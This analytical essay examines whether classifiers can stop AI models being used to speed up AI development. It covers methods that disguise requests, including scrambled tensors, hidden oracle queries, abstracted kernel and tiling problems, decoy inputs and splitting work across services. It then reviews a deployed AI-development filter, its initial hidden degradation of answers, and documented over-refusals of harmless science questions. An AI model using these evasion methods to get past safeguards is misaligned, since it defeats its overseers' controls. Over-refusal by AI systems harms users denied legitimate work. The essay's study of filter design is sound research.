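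Some problems let a user hide her specific question from the oracle that answers it. Suppose she wants to know which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. She picks a secret number, say 7, and multiplies 9 by 2⁷. The product leaves a remainder of 8, so she asks the oracle which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 8. It answers 3, and she subtracts her 7 to get −4. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps, so −4 is equivalent to 6, and 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 9. If she picks the secret number at random, she is equally likely to send any of the possible questions whatever her real one was, so the question she sends reveals nothing about the 9.

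Their main result, as summarized in *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles (Extended Abstract)* (1990), was that a user limited to polynomial time can't do this for an NP-hard function while hiding everything about x except its size. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory. Finding the best schedule and finding the shortest tensor decomposition are both NP-hard in general, so the result applies to a user who consults a general solver for either.

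This is of limited help to a filter. The theorem shows that some information about x must leak, but not which information, and what leaks could be irrelevant to AI. It also counts information as revealed if the oracle could work it out with unlimited computing power, whereas a filter has to decide within seconds or minutes. Finally, it applies only to a single oracle. The 1990 paper describes ways to hide questions by spreading them over several oracles, and one version works even if the oracles conspired beforehand. Someone who divides a problem among competing services that keep separate records is in a similar position.

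More fundamentally, hiding a problem is different from hiding its purpose. The user in the example hides her number but not the kind of calculation she wants, while a person who submits the plain multiplication tensor hides the purpose and nothing about the problem. Using random coordinates hides only which version of the tensor the user started from, and a filter doesn't need that information to determine whether the task is matrix multiplication.

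Cryptography also gives reason for caution about filters in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for some language models, no prompt filter computationally weaker than the model can reliably catch harmful requests.

### Different problems with useful answers

Some problems can help with matrix multiplication without being matrix multiplication in any coordinates. One is inverting a matrix, or finding the matrix that undoes its effect. Let A and B be square matrices of the same size and I the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. The larger matrix with the rows

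(I, A, 0), (0, I, B), (0, 0, I)

has an inverse with the rows

(I, −A, AB), (0, I, −B), (0, 0, I).

The product AB appears in the top right corner, so a fast enough method for inverting matrices also gives a fast method for multiplying them. The larger matrix is three times as wide as A, so multiplying this way would usually be slower than multiplying directly, and a kernel engineer would have no reason to do it. But this reduction shows how a list of targets grows. If the list includes fast matrix multiplication, there is a theoretical case for adding fast inversion, on which much of scientific computing depends, and then every problem whose solution would lead to fast inversion.

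An expert can at least add inversion, because the connection is already known. For other problems, there is no connection to find until somebody invents a method that uses the answer. The polynomials that Muon needs are the clearest example. J. D. Roberts introduced the matrix sign function in a 1971 report on control engineering. In the same year, Åke Björck and C. Bowie published a family of methods for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one, the simplest of which is the cubic rule 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. These methods were a topic in numerical analysis for more than 50 years before Muon brought them into AI training in 2024.

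The correct classification of such a problem therefore depends on the date. In 2020, even the best-informed AI engineers would have had no reason to include polynomials for approximating the polar factor in a list of bottlenecks.

Letting the problem through in 2020 would have done no harm for the first few years, because nobody could have used the answer in Muon yet. But the operator can't take an answer back once a use for it appears. It could search its old records for requests that now match the list, but it would learn only who had the answers. In the actual case, the cubic rule had been in libraries for decades, so a filter introduced in 2024 could have blocked only improvements on it, like the polynomials of Amsel and colleagues.

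The defender's reply also fails for the person who invents a new use, because a list is most out of date for the newest ideas. The inventor of a method like Muon knows that it needs polar factors before anyone who maintains a filter does. Until the method becomes public, the inventor can ask for the best polynomials in ordinary mathematical language, without disguising the request.

In principle, a filter could try to predict new uses instead of relying on a list. It might ask a capable language model whether a solution to the submitted problem could make any part of training cheaper. This might work well for uses that already exist but are missing from the list. In 2020, a correct answer for the polar factor would have required the model to invent something like Muon. A filter that could do this regularly would itself be doing AI research, and its explanations for blocking problems would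 be worth more to an AI company than many of the answers it withheld.

### What a list of known targets covers

A list of known targets can cover changes of notation fairly well if its maintainers include the common ways of writing each problem. How well it covers changes of coordinates depends on the entry. Multiplication of square matrices has a proven test, within the limits on the number system. For the polynomials, the obvious change is to stretch or shrink the interval from ℓ to u. A filter can undo this by dividing both ends by u, since only their ratio matters. Schedules have no comparable theorem, so the filter would have to rely on a model's judgement or a collection of standard forms. A different problem with a useful answer stays off the list until someone discovers the connection and adds the problem.

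Even a perfect match doesn't show why someone submitted a problem, and an attempt to disguise the problem can be better evidence. A mathematician who wants to know the fewest multiplications possible has little reason to scramble the tensor, so a filter might let the plain version through and hold the scrambled one for review. This rule would wrongly hold some work in computer algebra, where researchers study this kind of scrambled input, and an AI engineer who knew the rule would submit the plain version.

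## How much survives when hardware and workload details are removed

Scrambling a tensor takes an AI engineer almost no effort, but reducing other tasks to mathematics removes some of their value. If the details that make an answer useful also reveal that the task involves AI, the engineer has to choose between a worse answer and a request that a filter can recognize. The filter should work best on kernels, because they have to run fast on a particular chip.

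### Choosing tiles on paper

The blocks that a kernel fits into fast memory are its tiles. Suppose a kernel multiplies A by B to get C, and each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. The kernel works on one tile of C at a time, M rows high and P columns wide. It keeps that tile in fast memory, brings in the matching parts of A and B in strips N numbers deep, and adds their products to the tile until it is complete. Every number in A has to travel from slow memory 4,096/P times and every number in B 4,096/M times, so the kernel loads

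4,096³ × (1/M + 1/P)

numbers in total. With M and P both equal to 1, that is about 137 billion. With both equal to 128, it is about 1.07 billion.

Larger tiles mean fewer loads, but the pieces of A, B and C must fit into fast memory together. If there is room for S numbers, the idealized problem is to choose whole numbers M, N and P that make 1/M + 1/P as small as possible while

MN + NP + MP ≤ S.

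Nothing in this problem refers to AI or a real chip, and the solution is simple. N doesn't affect the number of loads, so it should be 1, and M and P should be equal and slightly smaller than √S. For S = 16,640, the answer is M = P = 128. Tiles with M = N = P = 74 take up about the same space but need 1.7 times as many loads.

This answer could be very slow on a real chip. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip, moves and processes data in blocks of 8 by 128 numbers. Strips one number deep could leave most of each block empty. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), choosing good tile sizes also requires knowing which shapes the chip's matrix unit handles best, how much memory the neighbouring operations need, which extra steps the kernel includes, and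 how the compiler translates the code.

Running times can therefore change abruptly. In one test from *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a tile size of 16 cut a kernel's time from 6.78 to 4.90 microseconds. A tile size of 32 was worse, because the work in each group of threads grew faster than the number of groups fell. In *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026), a language model wrote many versions of six kernels. For attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others, the fastest version in the first round was about 31 times as fast as the slowest. For softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, the ratio was only about 1.3.

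A formula can capture part of this behaviour, so an engineer may be able to describe the chip without providing access to it. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a formula-based model for matrix multiplication on ordinary processors. Its developers used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, to search for quick rules for choosing tiles, and scored each rule against the tile sizes that their model rated best. But one of their starting programs relied on cache sizes, another was written for a set of AI instructions, and their matrix shapes came from language models in use. Cache sizes are numbers that anyone can relabel. The shapes are also numbers, but a filter could look for them, among other clues.

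### AlphaEvolve's engineering tasks

AlphaEvolve users supply a starting program, marking the parts the system may change, and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. They can add background such as equations, code or research papers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use the system for mathematics, also lists as an input a problem statement in ordinary language, which helps the model understand what the user wants.

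Google used AlphaEvolve to write a rule that chooses tile sizes for an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, based on the shape of the input matrices. The evaluator timed the kernel with those tile sizes on real TPUs. Google automatically collected realistic shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to optimize for, and kept the other half to test the rule on unseen shapes. The kernel's results stayed correct because the rule changed only the tile sizes.

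The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If the kernel now takes 1/1.23 of its former time, it previously took up about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues also report that the search took days, while engineers had needed months.

The data-centre task was closer to pure mathematics. Borg, the system that assigns Google's computing jobs to machines, sometimes leaves a machine with free memory but no free processors, or the reverse. Novikov and colleagues treated this as a packing problem with two quantities. AlphaEvolve had to write a function that scores each machine able to take a job, and Borg would favour the machine with the highest score. A simulator evaluated each function using past records of Google's jobs and machines, and the final test used a separate set of recent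 records.

AlphaEvolve found the function

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with eight processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with eight processors and 80 gigabytes free has m = 0.1 and scores −5.8. The function prefers the first machine, because the job would leave the second with 72 gigabytes of memory but only four processors to use it. After Google introduced the function across its data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

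That task could pass a filter without any disguise. Its records would show that the user runs a very large data centre, but not that the data centre trains AI models. Google's machines also do a lot of other work, so the 0.7% doesn't measure how much AI development sped up. Some of the recovered capacity may have gone to AI, but Novikov and colleagues don't say how much.

A user who didn't want to submit her own records could substitute someone else's. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, give a rough idea of how much benefit she would lose. They used a language model to write rules for caches, which must decide what to delete when they are full. Each of eight rules was developed on a single activity log and matched or beat 14 established methods on that log. Across the collections the logs came from, the rules beat all 14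 methods on 14% to 64% of logs, depending on the rule. Borrowed records might therefore keep some of the benefit, though caching is a different problem from assigning jobs to machines.

AlphaEvolve's two other engineering tasks differ more in how much they reveal about their purpose. In one, it edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a standard attention kernel, in a model that Google ran on GPUs. It made the kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Anyone who recognized the code would know it was for AI. In the other, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix unit to save space and power, although Google's design tools had independently found the same saving. A request to simplify a circuit without changing its output could come from almost any chip designer.

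### How much AlphaEvolve knew about the purpose

Novikov and colleagues' account of the kernel task omits the prompt, so it doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve identified the task as speeding up Gemini. The language models inside AlphaEvolve were versions of Gemini 2.0, which had presumably been trained on a lot of text about machine learning. The kernel was written in Pallas, a Google tool for programming AI chips, so a model given the code could probably have inferred what it was for.

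The task itself needed much less detail. A person could ask for a rule that turns one set of whole numbers into another, time each proposal on her own TPU, and return only the score, without saying what the numbers meant or what the score measured. This might have produced the same 23%, but nobody has reported trying it. The system would probably need more attempts, because it could not use general knowledge about memory or matrix units without being told that the numbers were tile sizes.

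Novikov and colleagues tested prompts with no explicit information about the problem on two mathematical tasks, decomposing tensors and packing spheres around a central sphere. Results were worse on both. The information that helped could be entirely mathematical, so the test shows that context matters but not that a user has to mention AI.

### Kernel search with and without the chip

Which matrix multiplication algorithm is fastest also depends on the chip. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), a variant of DeepMind's AlphaTensor earned an additional reward for algorithms that ran quickly on a chosen chip, either an Nvidia V100 GPU or Google's TPU v2. For matrices cut into 4 × 4 blocks, it found algorithms that used as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions, but ran faster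 because the compiler could combine their additions more efficiently. Algorithms tuned for one chip did not work as well on the other. The plain tensor problem would not have distinguished these algorithms from slower ones, but AlphaTensor did not need a description of the chip, because the chip affected it only through a number in the reward.

Recent work on kernels gives some idea of how much that number helps. Che and Peng compared kernels that a language model wrote without a search with kernels from their own search, which timed each candidate on an Nvidia A100 GPU and kept the fastest. For a grouped convolution, an operation common in image processing, the unsearched kernel was 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, and the searched one was 5.7 to 6.7 times as fast. For softmax, the unsearched kernel was about as fast as PyTorch, and the searched one was 1.25 to 1.33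 times as fast. For multiplying a matrix by a vector, neither was faster than PyTorch. The search also had many more attempts, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. But a user without timings would have no way to pick the fastest of many attempts.

Many systems supply profiler data as well as the running time. A profiler is a program that records what the chip is doing, such as how often it waits for memory. In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), Gai, Zhang and colleagues turned these records into advice for the language model. For example, if the chip was using its matrix units less than 10% of the time, the advice might be to rewrite the program with a library that uses them. On 42 tasks, this advice gave a 125% higher speedup than passing on the raw measurements. It also did significantly better than giving no profiling feedback.

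Other experiments suggest that general knowledge of the chip can matter more than measurements from it. *CuTeGen* (2026) describes a system whose prompts explain how to write kernels with CuTe, an Nvidia programming tool. In separate tests, the researchers removed these explanations and the profiling feedback. Removing the explanations lowered the average speedup the most, from 1.35 to 1.12. In *Less is more* (2026), reducing the feedback from four measurements to two lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.30.

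A user who hides the chip's identity would lose some of this knowledge. *KernelBenchX* (2026) warns that a model without hardware information can't determine whether a tile will fit in fast memory, so it writes code for an average chip that may run badly on a real one. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that developers often put this information into the prompt. For example, one system adds the target GPU's cache size and the number of threads the GPU runs in lockstep. A user could submit such numbers without the chip's name, but a capable model or a filter might identify the chip from them.

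In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), Qu, Wang and colleagues gave their system the PyTorch definition of each operation, the array shapes and the number formats, but no kernel to copy. The system repeatedly timed its attempts on Nvidia B200 GPUs. Across 209 problems, its kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's standard version. Requiring the agents to consult otherwise optional reference material brought no measurable improvement, and the researchers concluded that the supply of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did.

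An engineer who scores candidates privately can provide those measurements herself. She might not need to do this for long, since the first 2% of the candidates that Qu and colleagues evaluated produced 81% of the improvement. But they ran more than a thousand agents at once, so even 2% may be a lot of candidates.

Replacing the chip's details with a score works better for tuning a kernel than for writing one. A rule for choosing tiles can be a function of a few whole numbers, but a finished kernel has to use instructions that its chip supports. Qu and colleagues' kernels had a median length of about 7,000 lines, and 77% of them named matrix instructions specific to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A filter that read the answers could identify the hardware immediately, but not always the purpose. The user can replace a PyTorch definition with a formula, and the formula for softmax is also the one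 physicists use to calculate how likely a system is to be in each energy state.

Array shapes are harder to remove. Google's rule was useful partly because it suited the shapes that Gemini's kernel actually received. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's system for writing kernels, similarly says that human experts might see that two operations could share a kernel, but that finding tile sizes that suit the shapes in real use takes extensive trial and error. A user could add decoy shapes to the list, but she would then also be optimizing for matrices she doesn't need. Many kernel requests therefore contain evidence that a filter could use, but it is mostly about the chip and the sizes of the arrays.

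### Encrypted computation on AI chips

That evidence can also be misleading. Gorantala and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data but can take 100 to 100,000 times as much computation and memory as the same work on ordinary data. TPUs can help because they multiply matrices quickly, so the researchers rewrote the multiplication of two polynomials as a matrix-vector multiplication.

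The request would have looked a lot like AI work. The prompt told the model to act as an expert in optimizing programs for TPUs, and listed the TPU v5e's clock speed, memory sizes and performance in several low-precision formats. It also suggested considering 8-bit numbers for extra speed. The starting programs came from two encryption libraries written with Google's usual machine learning tools. The evaluator ran each candidate on a real TPU, and the search used 100 TPUs.

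Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve had improved three operations. The largest gain was in bootstrapping, which refreshes encrypted data so that a computer can keep working on it, and which went from 10 to 4 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve first grouped eight rounds of a loop so that the chip could reuse data it had already loaded. It then split a large array in two so that the chip could load some data while working on the rest. The biggest speedup came from removing a conversion to 8-bit whole numbers, which was unnecessary because the values ranged from 0 to 255 and bfloat16 could already represent them exactly. In another encryption scheme, AlphaEvolve made shifting the entries of an encrypted list 1.31 times as fast and multiplying two such lists 1.18 times as fast.

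A filter that relied on the chip, the number formats or the presence of matrix multiplication would have blocked this work. One that read the evaluator could have done better, because the tests included steps that are of no use to someone tuning a kernel for a language model. They encrypted random inputs, ran the calculation, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. They also checked that any changes to the encryption settings preserved a standard level of security.

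Even this example has some connection to AI. Gorantala and colleagues note that people often use the second scheme for machine learning on private data, so a faster version might speed up some AI models when they run in encrypted form. One study also can't show how common such requests are, so the mention of a TPU may still be fairly strong evidence of AI work.

AI vocabulary can mislead a filter in a similar way. AlphaEvolve's search for tensor decompositions began with a program that used Adam, a method best known for training neural networks, along with a loss function and a learning rate. The search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. A filter might have blocked the program because it looked like AI training, even if the user were a mathematician interested in the smallest possible number of multiplications.

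The encryption study also provides some of the clearest evidence that removing a problem's context can make its solution less useful. The researchers first asked AlphaEvolve to optimize isolated operations, such as polynomial multiplication, but this did not speed up the complete calculation. They made progress when they let it change a larger routine and scored it on total bootstrapping time, which fell from 10 to 5.6 milliseconds. An AI engineer who submitted only a small, anonymous piece of her training program could run into the same problem. But Google's rule for choosing tiles was also a small piece, and it still reduced Gemini's training time.

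The amount lost by removing hardware and workload details therefore varies by task, as does the amount of information the full version could give a filter. The table compares tensor decomposition and kernels with two tasks from earlier sections, scheduling and the polynomials for the matrix sign function.

| Task | What the abstract version keeps | What someone must restore afterwards | What the full version reveals |
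|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor decomposition | The entire search for fewer multiplications | A working kernel, checks for rounding errors, and timing on a chip | The chip, if the evaluator measures time; AI terms in the search program may say nothing about the purpose |
| Scheduling | Durations, job sizes, capacities and rules about order, all as plain numbers | Instructions for the real machines, and new numbers when the workload changes | For pipeline training, the forward and backward passes of a network; for a data centre, a large computing operation but not necessarily AI |
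| Matrix sign polynomials | The interval, the degree and the number of steps | Adjustments for low precision, and code that applies the polynomials in training | Muon, the weight matrices and the validation loss |
| Kernels | The data-movement problem, or a search for tile sizes with privately measured scores | Code for a particular chip, its number formats, and tests on the shapes in actual use | The chip, the array shapes and often the operation, though an AI chip may be running other work |

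## How often filters err: evidence from a deployed AI-development filter

A filter that detects traces of AI work in a request must still classify the request correctly. The clearest public example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 with a filter against requests to develop advanced AI. Fable 5 is a general model, not a mathematics-only system, and most of its users have no reason to hide what they are working on. The filter's record therefore reflects an easier task than detecting AI work in abstracted problems.

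### What Anthropic set out to block

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for a small number of vetted partners. Before releasing Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's output), and "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives as examples of this work building software pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected this last classifier not to affect the vast majority of AI development and research.

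The company's main stated reason was the pace of AI development. It worried that Claude could help other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers most willing to break those terms would gain the most if nothing else stopped them.

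After the launch, Anthropic added a national security reason for the filter. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. The filter was meant to protect that lead, for example by stopping people from using Claude to optimize chips made by foreign adversaries.

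These reasons call for different filters. A filter meant to slow AI development in general would also have to cover Anthropic's own staff, but one meant to protect a commercial or national lead only has to stop certain developers. Anthropic's examples are large engineering projects, not small tasks like finding polynomials for Muon. Someone who asked for a tensor decomposition might fall outside the filter's intended target even if the filter detected the request's purpose.

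### The invisible version and its reversal

When Anthropic's other new classifiers flagged a request, Anthropic told the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. At first, it did neither for requests flagged by the AI-development filter. Anthropic has since replaced its original description of the filter, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Under that description, Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the model less effective without telling the user. The company listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic's launch-day developer documentation listed refusal categories for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but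 none for AI development.

Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests per million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If the estimate was right, the filter wrongly flagged at most about 0.03% of harmless requests, even if every flag was a mistake. But the estimate doesn't show how many of the 300 were mistakes, or how many AI-accelerating tasks the filter missed. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate because users never learned which of their requests the filter had flagged.

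A small average effect across all traffic can also include a large effect on a few users. If the affected organizations sent 0.1% of all requests, the filter would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests, compared with about 1% if they sent 3% of all requests. Anthropic did not publish these organizations' share of requests.

AI researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the filter visible. The system card's changelog records the revision on June 11. In Claude's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. Companies that use Claude through its programming interface (API) receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have set another model to answer.

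Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible filter. Users can probe a visible filter because they see which requests it flags, so the developer needs time to make it robust. An invisible filter can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to launch quickly with "very few false positives". The company said that this was the wrong tradeoff, and warned that keeping the visible version robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

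The explanation is plausible. If people can learn roughly where a filter's limits are, the developer has to block a margin of harmless requests around the intended targets, and a wider margin means more false positives. But Anthropic hasn't said how much wider the margin became. Its revised description of the filter drops the 0.03% estimate without replacing it. There, Anthropic says only that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision later.

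Mowshowitz thought the visible filter was better even if it flagged ten times as many requests. Once users know that a model may secretly give them worse answers, they may suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks strange, so the secret filter could trouble far more people than it affected. With a visible fallback, a wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer but can report the mistake. Those reports give Anthropic some evidence of false positives, which it would have got only by chance with the secret filter.

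### What critics and evaluators found

Most critics objected to the policy more than to specific mistakes. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted several. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the filter strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would widen its lead without stopping the frontier from advancing.

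Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, came closer to describing a false positive. He suggested that the filter would fail people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, but his example was a sarcastic reply he had made up, not something Fable 5 had done.

According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic's filters were already affecting its research and programming on GPU inference (running trained models on GPUs). The complaint seems to date from before the AI-development filter became visible, so the firm may have inferred filtering from weak answers or run into one of the other filters. Even if the AI-development filter was responsible, it may not have made a mistake. Faster inference makes AI cheaper, so a request to speed it up is AI-accelerating even when the person asking isn't building a model.

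Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* listed debugging AI code and optimizing neural architecture among the affected tasks, but included no actual requests. It also reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the restriction in the model's documentation, although the system card described it.

Mistakes by Fable 5's other filters are better documented. A reporter for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards at launch "a little too trigger-happy".

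*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. It says Artificial Analysis, which evaluated the model before launch, saw it fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Evaluators who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks and said the filters had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology.

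Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and one in which each refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, so the filters must have stopped Fable 5 from answering at least about 38% of the questions. These are exam questions, so most of those refusals were probably false positives. But Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of its tasks didn't trigger the filters. Similarly, the AI-development filter could have a low average rate but a high rate for people who write training software.

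None of these results measures the AI-development filter on its own. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, a figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That figure doesn't isolate the filter either, because requests about AI development did not fall back at all when Anthropic published it.

### The filter after June 2026

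Anthropic has kept the filter and applied it to other models. *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for programmers, still included a "frontier_llm" refusal category in late November 2026. The guide names six models with safety classifiers, Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but doesn't specify which categories apply to each. Opus 5.5 certainly has the AI-development filter, because Anthropic reported that when the safeguards intervened on frontier LLM development tasks in benchmark tests, Opus 5 completed those tasks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also lists the classifier among those that can stop a request.

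It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented on November 9, kept the AI-development filter. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) described its classifiers as blocking high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, which doesn't settle the question. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve its safety and security. The delay slows some of Anthropic's own work, which partly answers Howard's complaint, but it does not apply the filter to Anthropic's researchers.

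The examples of targeted work have also changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, describes a "narrow set" of tasks that includes writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". The page doesn't define "non-standard", but the earlier statement about adversaries' chips suggests one possible meaning. An unusual AI chip is stronger evidence of AI work than an Nvidia GPU, so targeting such chips probably reduces false positives, but it presumably also lets through most kernel work that speeds up AI on ordinary hardware.

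The classifiers on these models check everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as the user's latest message, so their input may include the whole training program around a small question. A filter on a mathematics-only system that receives just a set of equations would have much less context.

In September, Anthropic said that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers had the lowest false positive rates. It therefore charges customers for requests that those classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output. Customers would be annoyed if they were often charged for wrongly refused requests, so the policy is some evidence for the claim, but Anthropic hasn't published the rates.

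The claim also depends on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) defines it as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic warns that a large share of biology questions with both helpful and harmful uses will fall back to a weaker model, and it doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. A drug designer with a harmless question may therefore get the weaker model without adding to the false positive rate, because Anthropic meant to block that kind of question. The same would be true of a student who needed training infrastructure for a harmless project. If every harmless task that a filter blocks is a false positive, both cases count, and the rate is higher than Anthropic's measurements suggest.

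There appears to be no published test of this filter on abstracted problems. Public sources show that Anthropic could deploy a filter against openly described AI development and keep it running, but they contain no measurement of how many AI-accelerating tasks the filter misses, whether or not the tasks are reworded.

### When targets are rare

Even a filter with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if few requests are targets. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000,000 requests are targets. This proportion matches Anthropic's 0.03%, but Anthropic was estimating how many requests the filter would affect, not how many were really targets. A filter that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,700 requests raises 270 correct alarms and 9,997 false ones, so only 2.6% of its 10,267 alarms are correct.

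In general, if π is the share of requests that are targets, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Only f varies in the table; the number of targets stays at 300 and the catch rate at 90%. In the middle row, f is 0.05%, the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers flagged, assuming all the flagged traffic was harmless.

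| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,997 | 10,267 | 2.6% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 770 | 35% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 370 | 73% |

For half of its alarms to be right, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.027% of harmless requests. Catching more targets would barely help. Even if the filter with a 1% false-positive rate caught all 300 targets, only 2.9% of its alarms would be right.

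How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a flagged request goes to a slightly weaker model, a 1% false-positive rate gives users a weaker answer to one harmless request in 100, which many would accept. If the operator closes the user's account after each alarm, being wrong about 97 of every 100 alarms would be indefensible. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, the first filter in the table creates about 856 hours of work per million requests and the last about 31.

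Anthropic has published rates for another system that are close to those in the first row. In this system, Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, it catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today. If harmful conversations were as rare as the targets in the illustration, about 2.3% of the alarms would be correct at the 78% rate. The real share of harmful conversations is unknown, and the system looks for harmful use in general, not AI development. Anthropic uses it only to choose conversations for further investigation and leaves blocking to other safeguards, which is sensible for a system that may raise many false alarms.

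Targets might make up a larger share of requests to a mathematics-only system, since it would handle no everyday conversation and AI engineers would have good reason to use it. If 5% of its requests were targets, and a filter had a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate, about 83% of the requests it flagged would be targets. But a 1% false-positive rate would be harder to achieve, because the harmless requests would look more like the targets. A filter that easily distinguishes a recipe from a training pipeline may be unable to distinguish a physicist's polynomials from an AI engineer's.

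### The limit set by similar requests

The more alike the two kinds of request are, the worse even the best possible filter must do. The limit comes from the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let P(x) be the probability that a request made to speed up AI has the content x, and Q(x) the same probability for a request made for any other reason. The distance is

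TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where Σ means adding up over every possible x. It ranges from 0, when the two kinds of request are equally likely to have any given content, to 1, when they never have the same content. For every filter that sees only x,

catch rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

An invented example shows why. Suppose that requests come in only three forms, with the following shares.

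| Form of the request | Requests made to speed up AI | Other requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions neural networks | 40% | 5% | +35 points |
| Describes a kernel and a chip | 30% | 15% | +15 points |
| States plain mathematics | 30% | 80% | −50 points |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 50 points, so the distance is 0.5. A filter that blocks only requests that mention neural networks catches 40% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a gap of 35 points. If it also blocks kernel requests, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 20%, a gap of 50 points, which is the maximum. Blocking some of the plain mathematics too would catch more targets, but it would raise the false positive rate by more than the catch rate.

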